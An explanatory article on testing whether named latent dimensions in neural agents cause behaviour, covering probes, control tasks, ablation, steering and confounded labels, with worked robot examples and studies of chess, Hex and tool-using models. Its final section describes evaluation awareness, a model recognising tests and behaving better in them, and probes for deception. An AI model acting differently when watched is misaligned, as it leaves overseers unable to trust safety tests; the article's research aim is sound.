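# Testing whether a labelled latent dimension drives an agent's behaviour: correlation, ablation, intervention and spurious labels

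## What a labelled latent dimension is, and what it means to call it real

A labelled latent dimension is a single quantity inside an artificial agent that is named after a human concept. The agent may be a robot controller, a program that plays a game, or a language model that takes actions on a computer. Most such agents are neural networks, which turn an input into an action through a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers from the list before it. These numbers are called "latent" because they appear in neither the input nor the output. Researchers search them for a quantity that varies with a human concept, such as the location of a goal or the presence of danger, and name it after that concept. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computation produces its behaviour.

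A developer who trusts a dimension called "deception" may then use it to flag deception, or suppress it in the hope of making the model more honest. Both uses depend on what the dimension does inside the agent, and the correlations used to name it do not establish that.

### Where the dimensions and their labels come from

The simplest latent dimension is one activation, the value that one part of a network takes on a given input. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that navigates mazes towards a piece of cheese. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid over the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. In channel 55, the positive activations are where the cheese is. The researchers applied the label "cheese location" after looking at plots of the channels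 and judging that eleven of the 128 tracked the cheese.

A single activation is often a poor unit of analysis. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that a robot controller keeps track of far more things than any one layer has activations. A single activation therefore carries fragments of several unrelated signals, and a signal such as the one for moving the gripper is spread across several activations. So researchers also study directions. A direction v is a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer, and its value on an input is the weighted sum v·h = v₁h₁ + … + v_d h_d, where h is the layer's list of activations. A well-known example, found by Arditi and colleagues in chat models, separates requests the model refuses from requests it carries out. Its label comes from the contrast between prompts the researchers chose.

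A probe is a small classifier that takes activations and returns a probability for each value of some property. Researchers train it on examples with known answers and test it on examples outside the training set. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a probe for truth on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model from Google, while the model judged factual statements under an instruction to answer wrongly. Researchers choose a probe's label before training finds the dimension, so a classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones is called a "truth probe" whatever regularity it uses to separate them.

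A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where almost every coefficient fᵢ is zero on any one input. Each entry is an SAE feature. An encoder computes its coefficient fᵢ, which scales its decoder direction dᵢ in the sum. Standard training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features but doesn't use human concepts, so features are labelled only after training. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a game-playing agent, measures the match between a feature and a concept such as "selected shape" or "selected bucket" by precision, the share of decisions showing the concept among those on which the feature is active. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*,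 tied features of robot controllers to events such as contact and release. They located the events from the arm's motion alone, then scored each feature by how its activation changed around them. Language models now write many SAE labels automatically.

The last kind is a learned latent variable, found in models fitted to predict what an agent will do. Suppose such a model compresses a delivery robot's behaviour into two numbers, z₁ and z₂. An analyst notices that z₁ rises when the robot slows and calls it "caution"; z₂ appears to follow battery level. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims about language models, explain why such names are unstable. A second model could use u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which each blend caution with battery level, then undo the mixing in its next step and predict exactly as well. Unless the data or the training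 method rules out such mixtures, predictive accuracy is no reason to prefer the first model to the second.

Researchers call several of these objects "features", but they use the word differently. For Joshi and colleagues, a feature is a subspace, and whether it means anything is a separate empirical question. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a feature's activation to be both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. A reader can therefore learn little from a report of a "deception feature" without knowing which standard the researchers applied.

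### Readable, used, and used as labelled

The statement that a dimension is real can mean three things, and each asks for more evidence than the one before:

- *Readable*: an observer can recover the concept from the dimension.
- *Used*: the agent's behaviour depends on the dimension.
- *Used as labelled*: the behaviour depends on it in the way the concept's name implies, including in situations where the concept and its usual companions come apart.

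Philosophers of cognitive science have made similar distinctions. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property when it bears information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. To motivate the third condition, Harding gives the example of a language model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might explain the mistake by saying that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an internal state can misclassify a word.

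*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to this scheme. It argues that tying representation to a particular task makes the resulting claims less general, and it rejects error as a criterion, saying that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself. The dispute is about what to call a representation, and errors are useful for testing a label on either view. If a dimension called "darkness" wrongly takes its night-time value on a bright day, an agent that uses it as labelled should behave as it does at night.

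Measurements show a gap between what a probe can read from a model and what the model uses. Tiwari and colleagues decomposed their truth probe into SAE features and ranked the features twice, once by alignment with the probe's weights and once by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to small changes in each feature. Only two features appeared in the top 16 of both lists, and 22 in the top 200 of both. Removing groups of features that ranked high on both lists while the model ran flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of its answers, depending on the size of the group. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily disturbed the probe's own reading the most, but flipped 6 per cent of answers, compared with 1 per cent for random features.

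Some of this gap comes from how the features were ranked. Alignment with a probe's weights ignores how active a feature is, and when the researchers selected features by both alignment and activation, removing them flipped 17.6 per cent. The probe-only features also had more effect than random ones, so calling them "unused" would be an overstatement. The experiment does show, for one probe in one model, that a feature's weight in a successful probe is a poor guide to its influence on the model's decisions. Some readable quantities may have no influence at all. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls them epiphenomenal, meaning present in the activations but not causally connected to the output.

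The same experiment also shows that a model can use a feature for something other than what its label suggests. Removing truth-related features from a model instructed to deceive changed 86 of its answers to 800 statements from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy, which was 40 per cent under the deceptive instruction, did not rise. The features behaved like evidence for answering "True", so labelling them "honesty" would have misdescribed their function, even though the model does use them.

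In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers can locate an internal structure, manipulate it and record the effects without knowing which human concept it matches, and there may be no such concept. Most methods start from a concept that people already have, so their successes cannot show that the network's distinctions are mostly human ones. The paper's stronger suggestion, that models contain important distinctions for which humans have no concept, remains a research programme, but finding a structure and naming it are separate tasks even if that suggestion is wrong.

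### Observing a value and setting it

A toy example makes the three claims exact. Let D be +1 in the dark and −1 in daylight, each with probability one half. A delivery robot has a latent dimension z that always equals D. The robot slows down with probability 0.9 when D = +1 and 0.1 when D = −1. Let S be +1 when it slows and −1 when it does not. Then z and S agree nine times in ten, so the average of their product is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Both have mean zero and variance one, so their correlation is also 0.8.

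The robot could be built in two ways. In the direct robot, the speed control reads z. In the bypass robot, the speed control reads a second copy of D elsewhere in the network, and nothing reads z. Both robots produce the same records of ordinary driving, with the same values of z, the same slowing and the same correlation of 0.8, so more nights of recording would not tell them apart.

An intervention tells the two robots apart. On a dark night, a researcher overwrites z with −1 and lets the rest of the network run. The direct robot now slows with probability 0.1, while the bypass robot still slows with probability 0.9.

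The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. The expression p(S | z = −1) is the probability that the robot slows when z happens to be −1, and p(S | do(z = −1)) is the probability that it slows when someone sets z to −1, which cuts the link between z and its usual causes. A researcher who observes z = −1 can infer that it is daytime, but setting z to −1 does not change whether it is dark. For the direct robot, both probabilities are 0.1. For the bypass robot, the first is also 0.1, but the second is 0.5, the average of 0.9 in the dark and 0.1 in daylight.

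The third case uses the direct robot again, but now the researcher has seen it meet hazards only in the dark. The robot slowed around them and z was high each time, so the researcher named z "caution". Setting z to −1 at night removes the slowing, as the name predicts. Then someone leaves a ladder across the path at noon. A cautious robot would slow, but this one has z = −1 because it is light, so it slows with probability 0.1.

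| What the speed control reads | Label on z | Correlation of z with slowing | Slowing in the dark under do(z = −1) | Slowing at a daylight hazard | What the label predicts at a daylight hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | darkness | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | little slowing |
| another copy of D | darkness | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | little slowing |
| z | caution | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | frequent slowing |

Intervening on z identifies the bypass robot, but it can't show whether z should be labelled "darkness" or "caution", because both labels predict the same result at night. Telling them apart requires a situation that is dark but safe, or well lit but dangerous.

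### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Interventions support several conclusions. A dimension is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when a researcher removes the dimension's information, and sufficient if the behaviour appears when a researcher supplies it. Barez and colleagues pair necessity with ablation, which deletes the component's contribution. They pair sufficiency with copying the component's activation from a run that contains the relevant information into a run that lacks it. In the direct robot, z passes both tests. Setting it to −1 at night removes the extra slowing, and setting it to +1 in daylight raises slowing from 0.1 to 0.9.

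A latent dimension can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it. A robot might slow with probability 0.9 whenever either of its two copies of D, one of which is z, reads dark. Setting z to −1 at night then changes nothing, because the other copy still reads dark, but setting z to +1 in daylight causes slowing. A researcher who ran only the ablation would wrongly conclude that the robot ignores z. If slowing required both copies to read dark, z would be necessary without being sufficient.

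Trained networks contain this kind of redundancy. Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and often redirected the maze network towards the corresponding part of the maze. Editing all eleven cheese-tracking channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still. They infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they did not find. Similarly, Barez and colleagues point out that the refusal direction can steer a model without being the only way the model represents refusal.

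Joshi and colleagues use a stricter definition of "necessary", under which the behaviour would not have occurred on this particular input without the component. Pearl sorts causal questions into association, intervention and counterfactual, and Joshi and colleagues classify necessity as counterfactual. Testing it requires a model of what else stays fixed, whereas most experiments report an average change over many inputs. The difference matters less here than in medicine, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same input but a doctor cannot do the same with a patient. It still matters for how results are worded, because a fall in the average rate of slowing does not show that z was responsible on any given night.

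Specificity is the extent to which an intervention changes the labelled behaviour without changing other behaviour. Harding shows why it matters with the example of a model choosing between "wave" and "waves" after "The man with the children". Suppose a researcher erases the information about which nouns are singular, and the model stops preferring "waves". If the edit also damaged the information about which noun is the subject, the result is weak evidence that the model was using number. An even simpler explanation is that the edit may have disrupted the model as a whole. Tiwari and colleagues checked for this kind of disruption and found that the model still gave a valid "True" or "False" after every removal.

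### A means of control is not yet an internal variable

Steering adds a multiple α of a direction v to a model's activations while the model runs. If the model refuses more often or becomes more polite as α increases, the experiment shows that p(y | do(h := h + αv)) changes with α, where h is the activations and y is the output. Joshi and colleagues argue that this "identifies a control handle" but does not establish that the model has an internal variable for refusal or politeness. For that, v must also mediate the model's own computation of the behaviour. The direction may instead mix several concepts, be one of many that work equally well, or push the model through a shortcut that it does not normally take.

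This can happen with the toy robots. Adding to z in daylight makes the direct robot slow down, which looks like a successful demonstration of "caution" even though that label is wrong. A dimension could also feed the brakes but stay at zero on every ordinary input. Steering along it would slow the robot, but the dimension wouldn't explain why the robot slows at night.

To support the larger claim, Joshi and colleagues ask for evidence that the direction has the same effect on new kinds of input and that this effect is specific. Ideally, interventions on the direction would also interact with the rest of the model's computation in the way a causal description based on the concept predicts. The theory of causal abstraction formalises this requirement. They reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. That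 count depends on the causal meanings they assigned to common verbs such as "encodes", so it reflects loose wording at least as much as unsound research.

Some researchers reply that control is their goal. Joshi and colleagues attribute to Nanda and others the pragmatic view that a method should be judged by its success on well-chosen practical tasks, and that questions about true internal variables can wait. That seems reasonable for a developer who needs more refusals on a familiar set of prompts. But the developer can't infer from success on those prompts that adjusting the dimension will work on unfamiliar ones, unless the tests have also ruled out the alternative explanations under which it would fail.

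### Four ways a label fails

An *unused dimension*, such as z in the bypass robot, carries the concept, but the agent's behaviour depends on something else. Correlation cannot reveal this failure, and an ablation that changes nothing only suggests it, because a redundant copy would produce the same result.

A *confounded label* names something that was correlated in the data with what the dimension actually encodes. For example, a dimension that encodes darkness might be labelled "caution". The agent may depend heavily on the dimension, so intervening on it changes the agent's behaviour and appears to confirm the wrong label.

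A *partial label* fits in some contexts or at some strengths but not in others. The maze network sometimes ignored the edited cheese location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese, and it was much harder to steer to some squares than to others. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, so a label based on one set of inputs can be accurate for those inputs and misleading for others.

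Finally, the dimension may be a *tool artefact*, a product of the method that found it. Joshi and colleagues note that automatically written descriptions of SAE features can score well even on random structure. Accurate reconstruction doesn't rule out an artefact either. When Jin and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in the robot controller OpenVLA with an SAE's reconstruction of them, the reconstruction captured 99.8 per cent of the variance, but the robot's success rate fell from 68 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The same procedure barely affected another controller, π0.5. In OpenVLA, the missing variance evidently mattered to the robot's actions, so a label on any of that SAE's features describes a version of the layer with which the robot almost always failed.

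## Measuring the correlation: probes, baselines and behavioural tests

Researchers can reject some labels using only recorded episodes, because an agent can't be using a dimension as labelled if the dimension doesn't track the concept. They can also use these recordings to choose which layer and direction to intervene on later.

### From a concept to a correlation

Researchers should first define the concept and the behaviour independently of each other. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) treats a concept as any function that takes the network's input and returns a number. For example, "has the bishop pair" returns 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. The behaviour measure comes from the agent's actions alone. If a researcher labelled a moment "dark" whenever the delivery robot slowed down, a probe trained on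 those labels would be a probe for slowing, and its correlation with slowing would not be evidence of a link between darkness and slowing.

The next step is to train a linear probe. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe computes p = σ(w·h + b), where w·h is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts w and b to make p match the concept's values, usually with a penalty on large weights to reduce fitting to noise. After training, w·h is the labelled dimension.

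Holding out whole episodes is the safest way to build a test set, because two neighbouring moments of one drive are almost identical, and a probe that memorised the first would get the second right. McGrath and colleagues split their chess data by position instead. That probably did little harm, since they sampled about 160,000 positions per continuous concept from 100,000 games, but splitting by position could badly inflate the score in a study of a few long episodes.

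The last step compares the probe's reading with what the agent does. Suppose a darkness probe is right nine times in ten, and its reading R is +1 for dark and −1 for light. In the bypass robot, R and the slowing S have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, only because both follow the true darkness D. In the direct robot, where the speed control follows the quantity that the probe reads, the correlation is 0.8.

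Those two figures are hard to tell apart in practice, but the cases differ on dark nights when the probe reads "light". The robot slows on 90 per cent of those nights in the first case and on 10 per cent in the second. Behaviour is therefore worth reporting separately for the inputs that the probe misclassifies. Even if behaviour closely matches the probe's readings on those inputs, the match is only a correlation, because a fogged camera could cause errors in the probe and the speed control through separate pathways.

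### What each baseline rules out

In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a hypothetical probe score of 87.8 is high or low. That depends on what the same kind of probe scores when the explanation being tested does not hold.

The first comparison is a probe on the raw observation. Average pixel brightness indicates darkness, so a probe on the robot's camera image might do as well as a probe on its tenth layer. If so, the network's processing hasn't made the concept any easier to read. Each layer computes its activations from the layer before, so processing can't add information about the input, but it can put that information into a form that a simple probe can use. McGrath and colleagues use the analogy of an encrypted image, which contains as much information as the original but is much harder to read.

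Running a probe on an untrained network tests whether learning contributed to the result. A network with random weights still mixes its inputs in thousands of ways, and some of those mixtures will correlate with a concept by chance. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes recovered substantial information from random features. Only the improvement over this baseline is evidence that training shaped the dimension.

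Both comparisons leave open the possibility that the probe itself did the learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They were studying whether ELMo, an early language model, represents parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Nothing about grammar predicts such tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined selectivity as

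selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equivalent in accuracy. However, the control task shows that the large non-linear probe could have reached nearly the same score by memorising, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy reveals little about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

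An agent's recordings have no vocabulary, so the control needs adapting. *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of networks that process sequences, shuffles labels by giving each sequence the complete list of labels from another. This preserves how the labels change over time and breaks only their link to the activations. On a task that requires tracking whether a count is odd or even, the control probes scored between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent, against a baseline of 50, while the real probes scored above 99.9.

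### Disputes over the control task

Random labels are not always a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task which gives each word one fixed tag doesn't resemble language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the control is pure memorisation, and a probe's ability to memorise may reveal little about how it handles the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a misleading result from a control task. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.5 per cent on the control, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. That gap made it look like the least selective method tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

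*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the message needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This length also reflects the probe's complexity, so a probe that succeeds by memorising scores worse than one that finds a simple rule.

Another approach is to build a better control. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, trained a language model on short programs that move a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. The training data included the first and last states of each run but not the states in between. To check whether the model represented those hidden states, they compared two probes on it. One predicted the true intermediate states, and the other predicted the states that would have occurred if the commands had meant something else. Unlike random labels, these false labels have the structure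 of a real world.

The comparison is valid only if the alternative world is at least as easy to probe as the real one. Jin and Rinard therefore require A(M′, M′) ≥ A(M, M) and A(M, M′) ≥ A(M′, M), where A(X, Y) is the accuracy of a probe for world Y's states on a model trained in world X, M is the real world and M′ is the alternative. If the true states are nevertheless easier to read from the real model, so that A(M, M) > A(M, M′), some of the accuracy must come from what the model learned. Their model passed this test. The method suits agents trained in simulators, where researchers can rewrite the rules, but is much harder to apply to a concept like deception.

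### When the concept is rare

Accuracy is a poor score for a concept that is nearly always absent. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recorded steps are dangerous. A probe that labels every step "safe" is 95 per cent accurate, although it detects none of the dangerous steps. A second probe detects 40 of the 50 dangerous steps and mislabels 60 safe steps as dangerous, so it is right on 930 steps and its accuracy is lower, at 93 per cent.

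The F1 of a class is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct detections of that class, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Macro F1 is the unweighted average over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The constant answer has an F1 of 0.97 for "safe" and 0 for "dangerous", so its macro F1 is 0.49. The second probe has 0.96 and 0.53, so its macro F1 is 0.75.

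*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) used macro F1 to score a probe that predicts whether a language-model agent's next tool call carries low, medium or high risk. McGrath and colleagues avoided class imbalance by giving each yes-or-no concept equal numbers of positive and negative positions. Balancing makes accuracy meaningful, but the result doesn't show how many false alarms the probe would raise in ordinary play, where the concept may be rare.

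### Reading concepts from AlphaZero

Two studies of AlphaZero established this approach for game-playing agents. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, without human examples. Its network proposes moves and estimates who will win, and a tree search uses both to look ahead.

In the chess study, McGrath and colleagues took their concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and added 116 of their own. They trained a probe for every concept at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points in its training. Each layer has 16,384 activations, so they used a penalty that drives most of the probe's weights to zero. As controls, they trained one probe on the raw board and another to predict a random number attached to each position.

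After 64,000 training steps, the probe accounted for more than 75 per cent of the variance in Stockfish's overall score from the tenth layer onwards. The figure was very low early in training, so the network's architecture alone doesn't explain the result. Some concepts, including threats, were easiest to read in an early layer and harder later. The network may have used them for an intermediate calculation and then dropped them, or stored them in a form that a linear probe misses.

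McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe's errors were largest. In all 12 of those where the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, White could capture the black queen. Stockfish's static score ignores such exchanges because its search handles them, while AlphaZero's network apparently takes them into account. "Stockfish score" was therefore a good label for the dimension on most positions, but not in the middle of a queen exchange. The researchers also say that their method measures only correlation, and that a probe cannot distinguish a concept from a confounder that accompanies it.

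In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) added a test of behaviour. They studied an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. Players learn patterns such as the bridge, which is two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of those cells, the player can still connect the pieces by filling the other.

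For each of nine such concepts, the researchers generated 2,500 boards for training and testing probes. Boards without the concept had the same number of pieces, but the pieces that would have formed the pattern were scattered at random. As a control, the researchers scrambled the cells of every board in the same way, which keeps all the information but destroys the geometry of Hex. Probes detected ladder patterns easily but with low selectivity, perhaps because ladders lie along the edge and have few possible positions.

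The behavioural test used 100 further boards per concept. For patterns that help a player, the researchers arranged the board so that the agent would win if it answered the opponent's move as the concept requires, and lose otherwise. For "dead" cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them, the agent passed if it never played there. By the end of training, the agent could use all the helpful patterns to win, but it still wasted moves on dead cells in 25 per cent of tests. Probe selectivity was also lower for dead and captured cells, so the probe and behavioural results roughly agreed across concepts.

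The probes and behavioural tests agreed less well over the course of training. Behaviour began to improve before the probe results did, which poses a problem for the idea that the agent first represents a concept and then acts on it. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the tree search first finds the winning replies by calculation, and the network later learns to imitate the search. If so, passing a behavioural test early in training is weak evidence about any dimension in the network.

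On causation, the paper states that "we do not run a counterfactual study". In particular, it doesn't show that the agent misplays a pattern on the boards where the probe fails to detect it. It also acknowledges that the agent could pass every test of a helpful pattern by following one general rule, blocking an opponent who is about to win.

### Agents that encode the need for a tool but don't act on it

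The Hex agent's behaviour mostly matched what probes could read, but a language-model agent's behaviour can differ from what probes read. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how six models decide whether to use a tool such as a calculator or a search engine. They based their labels on each model's own ability, making it answer without tools and marking a tool as necessary when the model failed. Tatsat and Shater instead took their labels from the next action in a reference dataset, which ignores that a strong model can manage without a tool that a weak one needs.

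Sun and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. They trained a linear probe on 900 tasks and tested it on 2,250 others. Its accuracy was between 85 and 89 per cent, and its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen tool-necessary task above a randomly chosen unnecessary one, so guessing gives 0.5.

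The models' behaviour was much less discriminating. On 750 easy tasks, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 tool calls and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482, although the six models could on average answer about 69 per cent of easy tasks unaided. Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" barely changed this. When the researchers began each reply with a sentence based on the probe's reading, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", calls fell by 38 per cent and accuracy fell by only 1.7 points. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which most mismatches between need and action occurred when the internal signal was correct but the model's action did not follow it.

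The evidence that the models "know" is weaker than the title implies. Many hard tasks are recognisable from their wording, such as trillion-scale sums or questions about invented places, so the probe may be responding to that wording. Sun and colleagues trained a second probe only to separate easy from hard tasks, and at one comparable setting it gave 82.2 per cent accuracy, against 84.8 for the original. They acknowledge that this comparison doesn't rule out surface cues. A classifier given only the task's text, the equivalent here of the raw-observation baseline, would be a more direct check. On six outside question-answering datasets, the original probe's AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80.

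In one of the paper's examples, the researchers told Llama-3.1-8B to reason about its need for a tool before acting. Its accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 per cent, while the probe still worked. But the model often wrote that it would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call. Since it had expressed the need in words, the drop looks more like a formatting problem than a failure to access the signal.

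### Why a readable concept can go unused

Researchers train a probe separately, after training the agent, so the agent's later layers need not use the direction the probe finds. The main probe in the tool study combined activations from every layer, and no single component of the model receives that combination. Probes on one middle layer did somewhat worse, with AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.92.

Networks also retain information that their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still predict tense from one of these networks with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for the same network trained on mixed tenses. Much of that information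 came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, both figures dropped to about 63 per cent, still above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

The researchers then ran a test without natural language. They trained networks to tell whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. Probes detected the "c" well above chance. Networks with smaller internal representations retained less of this useless information, which suggests that large models may carry a lot of it. Neither an untrained network nor a control task guards against this problem, because the trained network does encode the information.

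Tatsat and Shater set selected SAE features to zero in their probe's input and ran the probe again. As they point out, this identifies the features the probe relies on but doesn't show whether the agent relies on them.

For tool calls, the reason for the gap is unknown. An unnecessary call usually still leads to a right answer, so training may have done little to discourage it. The signal may also influence the decision, but less than the models' habit of using whatever tools are available.

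### What a good correlation establishes

If a probe does well on new episodes and clearly beats all the baselines, training has made the concept, or something that accompanied it in the data, easy to read at that point in the network. Belinkov concludes that relative claims are safer than absolute ones. If the probe and the data stay the same, we can reasonably say that a concept is easier to extract from one layer than another, or later in training than earlier.

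Correlation is enough for some purposes, such as monitoring. A monitor's reading has to predict what matters on the inputs the monitor will receive, but the agent doesn't have to use the same quantity.

A failed probe is also evidence, and Ravichander and colleagues argue that it can be more informative than a successful one. But it does not prove that the network lacks the concept. McGrath and colleagues warn that a sparse linear probe can miss a concept that the network spreads over many squares of a board.

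A strong correlation also makes it more likely that an intervention will have an effect. Belinkov cites a study by Lovering and others in which a model's predictions tended to follow the properties that were easiest to extract from it. The probe also supplies the direction to remove or change, and researchers have used probes this way on a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

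## Finding out whether the label names a confound

A probe can beat every baseline and still track a confound, which is something that merely occurred alongside the concept in the probe's training data. Darkness was the confound for the delivery robot's "caution" dimension.

The most closely studied case is evaluation awareness, a language model's internal recognition that it is in a test rather than in ordinary use. A model that recognises tests might behave better in them than elsewhere, and safety tests would then overstate its safety. Researchers can ask a model whether it was in a test, or count how often its written reasoning mentions one, but the two measures can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked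 afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent of evaluations, against 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned evaluation unprompted in 2.3 per cent of cases, against 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. Results like these have led researchers to look for the recognition in the model's activations instead.

### How a contrast picks up a confound

The usual method is to average the activations on evaluation prompts, average those on ordinary requests, and subtract the second average from the first. The resulting direction tracks whatever differs, on average, between the two sets.

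Suppose c is 1 for an evaluation prompt and 0 for an ordinary request, and f is 1 for benchmark format, such as multiple choice, and 0 for casual text. Suppose a layer's activations are h = c·u + f·w, plus parts that don't matter here, where u and w are perpendicular directions with lengths 1 and 3. If all the evaluation prompts are in benchmark format and all the ordinary requests are casual, the difference between the two groups' average activations is v = u + w. Then v·h is 10 for the evaluation prompts and 0 for the ordinary requests, so a cut-off at 5 separates them perfectly.

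The remedy is to collect all four combinations of concept and confound in equal numbers. Half the prompts on each side are then in benchmark format, so the w terms cancel and v = u.

| Prompt | Value from the two-set contrast (v = u + w) | Value from the crossed contrast (v = u) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 10 | 1 |
| Evaluation, casual | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary request, benchmark format | 9 | 0 |
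| Ordinary request, casual | 0 | 0 |

The two middle rows are the off-diagonal cells, where the concept and the confound disagree. The two-set contrast gets both rows wrong, and a test that used only the other two rows could not reveal these errors.

Crossing removes w completely only if the cells are balanced. If three quarters of the evaluation prompts and one quarter of the ordinary requests were in benchmark format, v would be u + ½w. The calculation also assumes that the two contributions add. A network might represent a multiple-choice test differently from a conversational one, and the crossed direction would then be an average that describes neither well.

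### A probe for format

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) built the four cells for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The evaluation prompts in benchmark format came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test general knowledge, science and arithmetic. The casual requests in conversational format came from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. For casual requests in benchmark format, Devbunova had another language model rewrite ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The conversational evaluation prompts were the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning benchmark.

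Devbunova trained a standard probe on the two cells used in earlier studies, after matching their prompt lengths, and a second probe on all four cells. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24. Results at the other layers were similar.

| Training data | Evaluation, benchmark format | Evaluation, conversational | Ordinary, conversational | Ordinary, benchmark format |
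|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cells | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Four cells | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe classified 99 per cent of prompts correctly in the cells it was trained on, but less than 3 per cent in the off-diagonal cells. It depended on layout rather than tone, since it still classified requests rewritten in formal academic prose, without a benchmark template, as ordinary use. Some of the first rewrites accidentally included answers, and the probe then classified only 55 to 70 per cent of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation, so an overlooked difference between cells can hide a confound as well as create one.

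The second probe's success is harder to interpret because both of its ordinary cells came from ShareGPT and neither of its evaluation cells did. A probe that recognised the typical content of ShareGPT requests could have got the same scores, and the test could not rule this out because its prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. Neither probe classified any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests used in safety tests, as evaluation. The study covers only one model and linear probes.

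The conversational evaluation prompts are another weak point. Devbunova counts the opening line of a MuTual dialogue as an evaluation prompt only because of its source, and the model may have had no way of telling that it was one. If so, the standard probe's 0 per cent could accurately reflect what the model recognised. Donnelly and colleagues raise the same problem about all labels based on a prompt's source. The 94.5 per cent figure doesn't depend on the MuTual proxy, so it is the stronger evidence against the standard probe.

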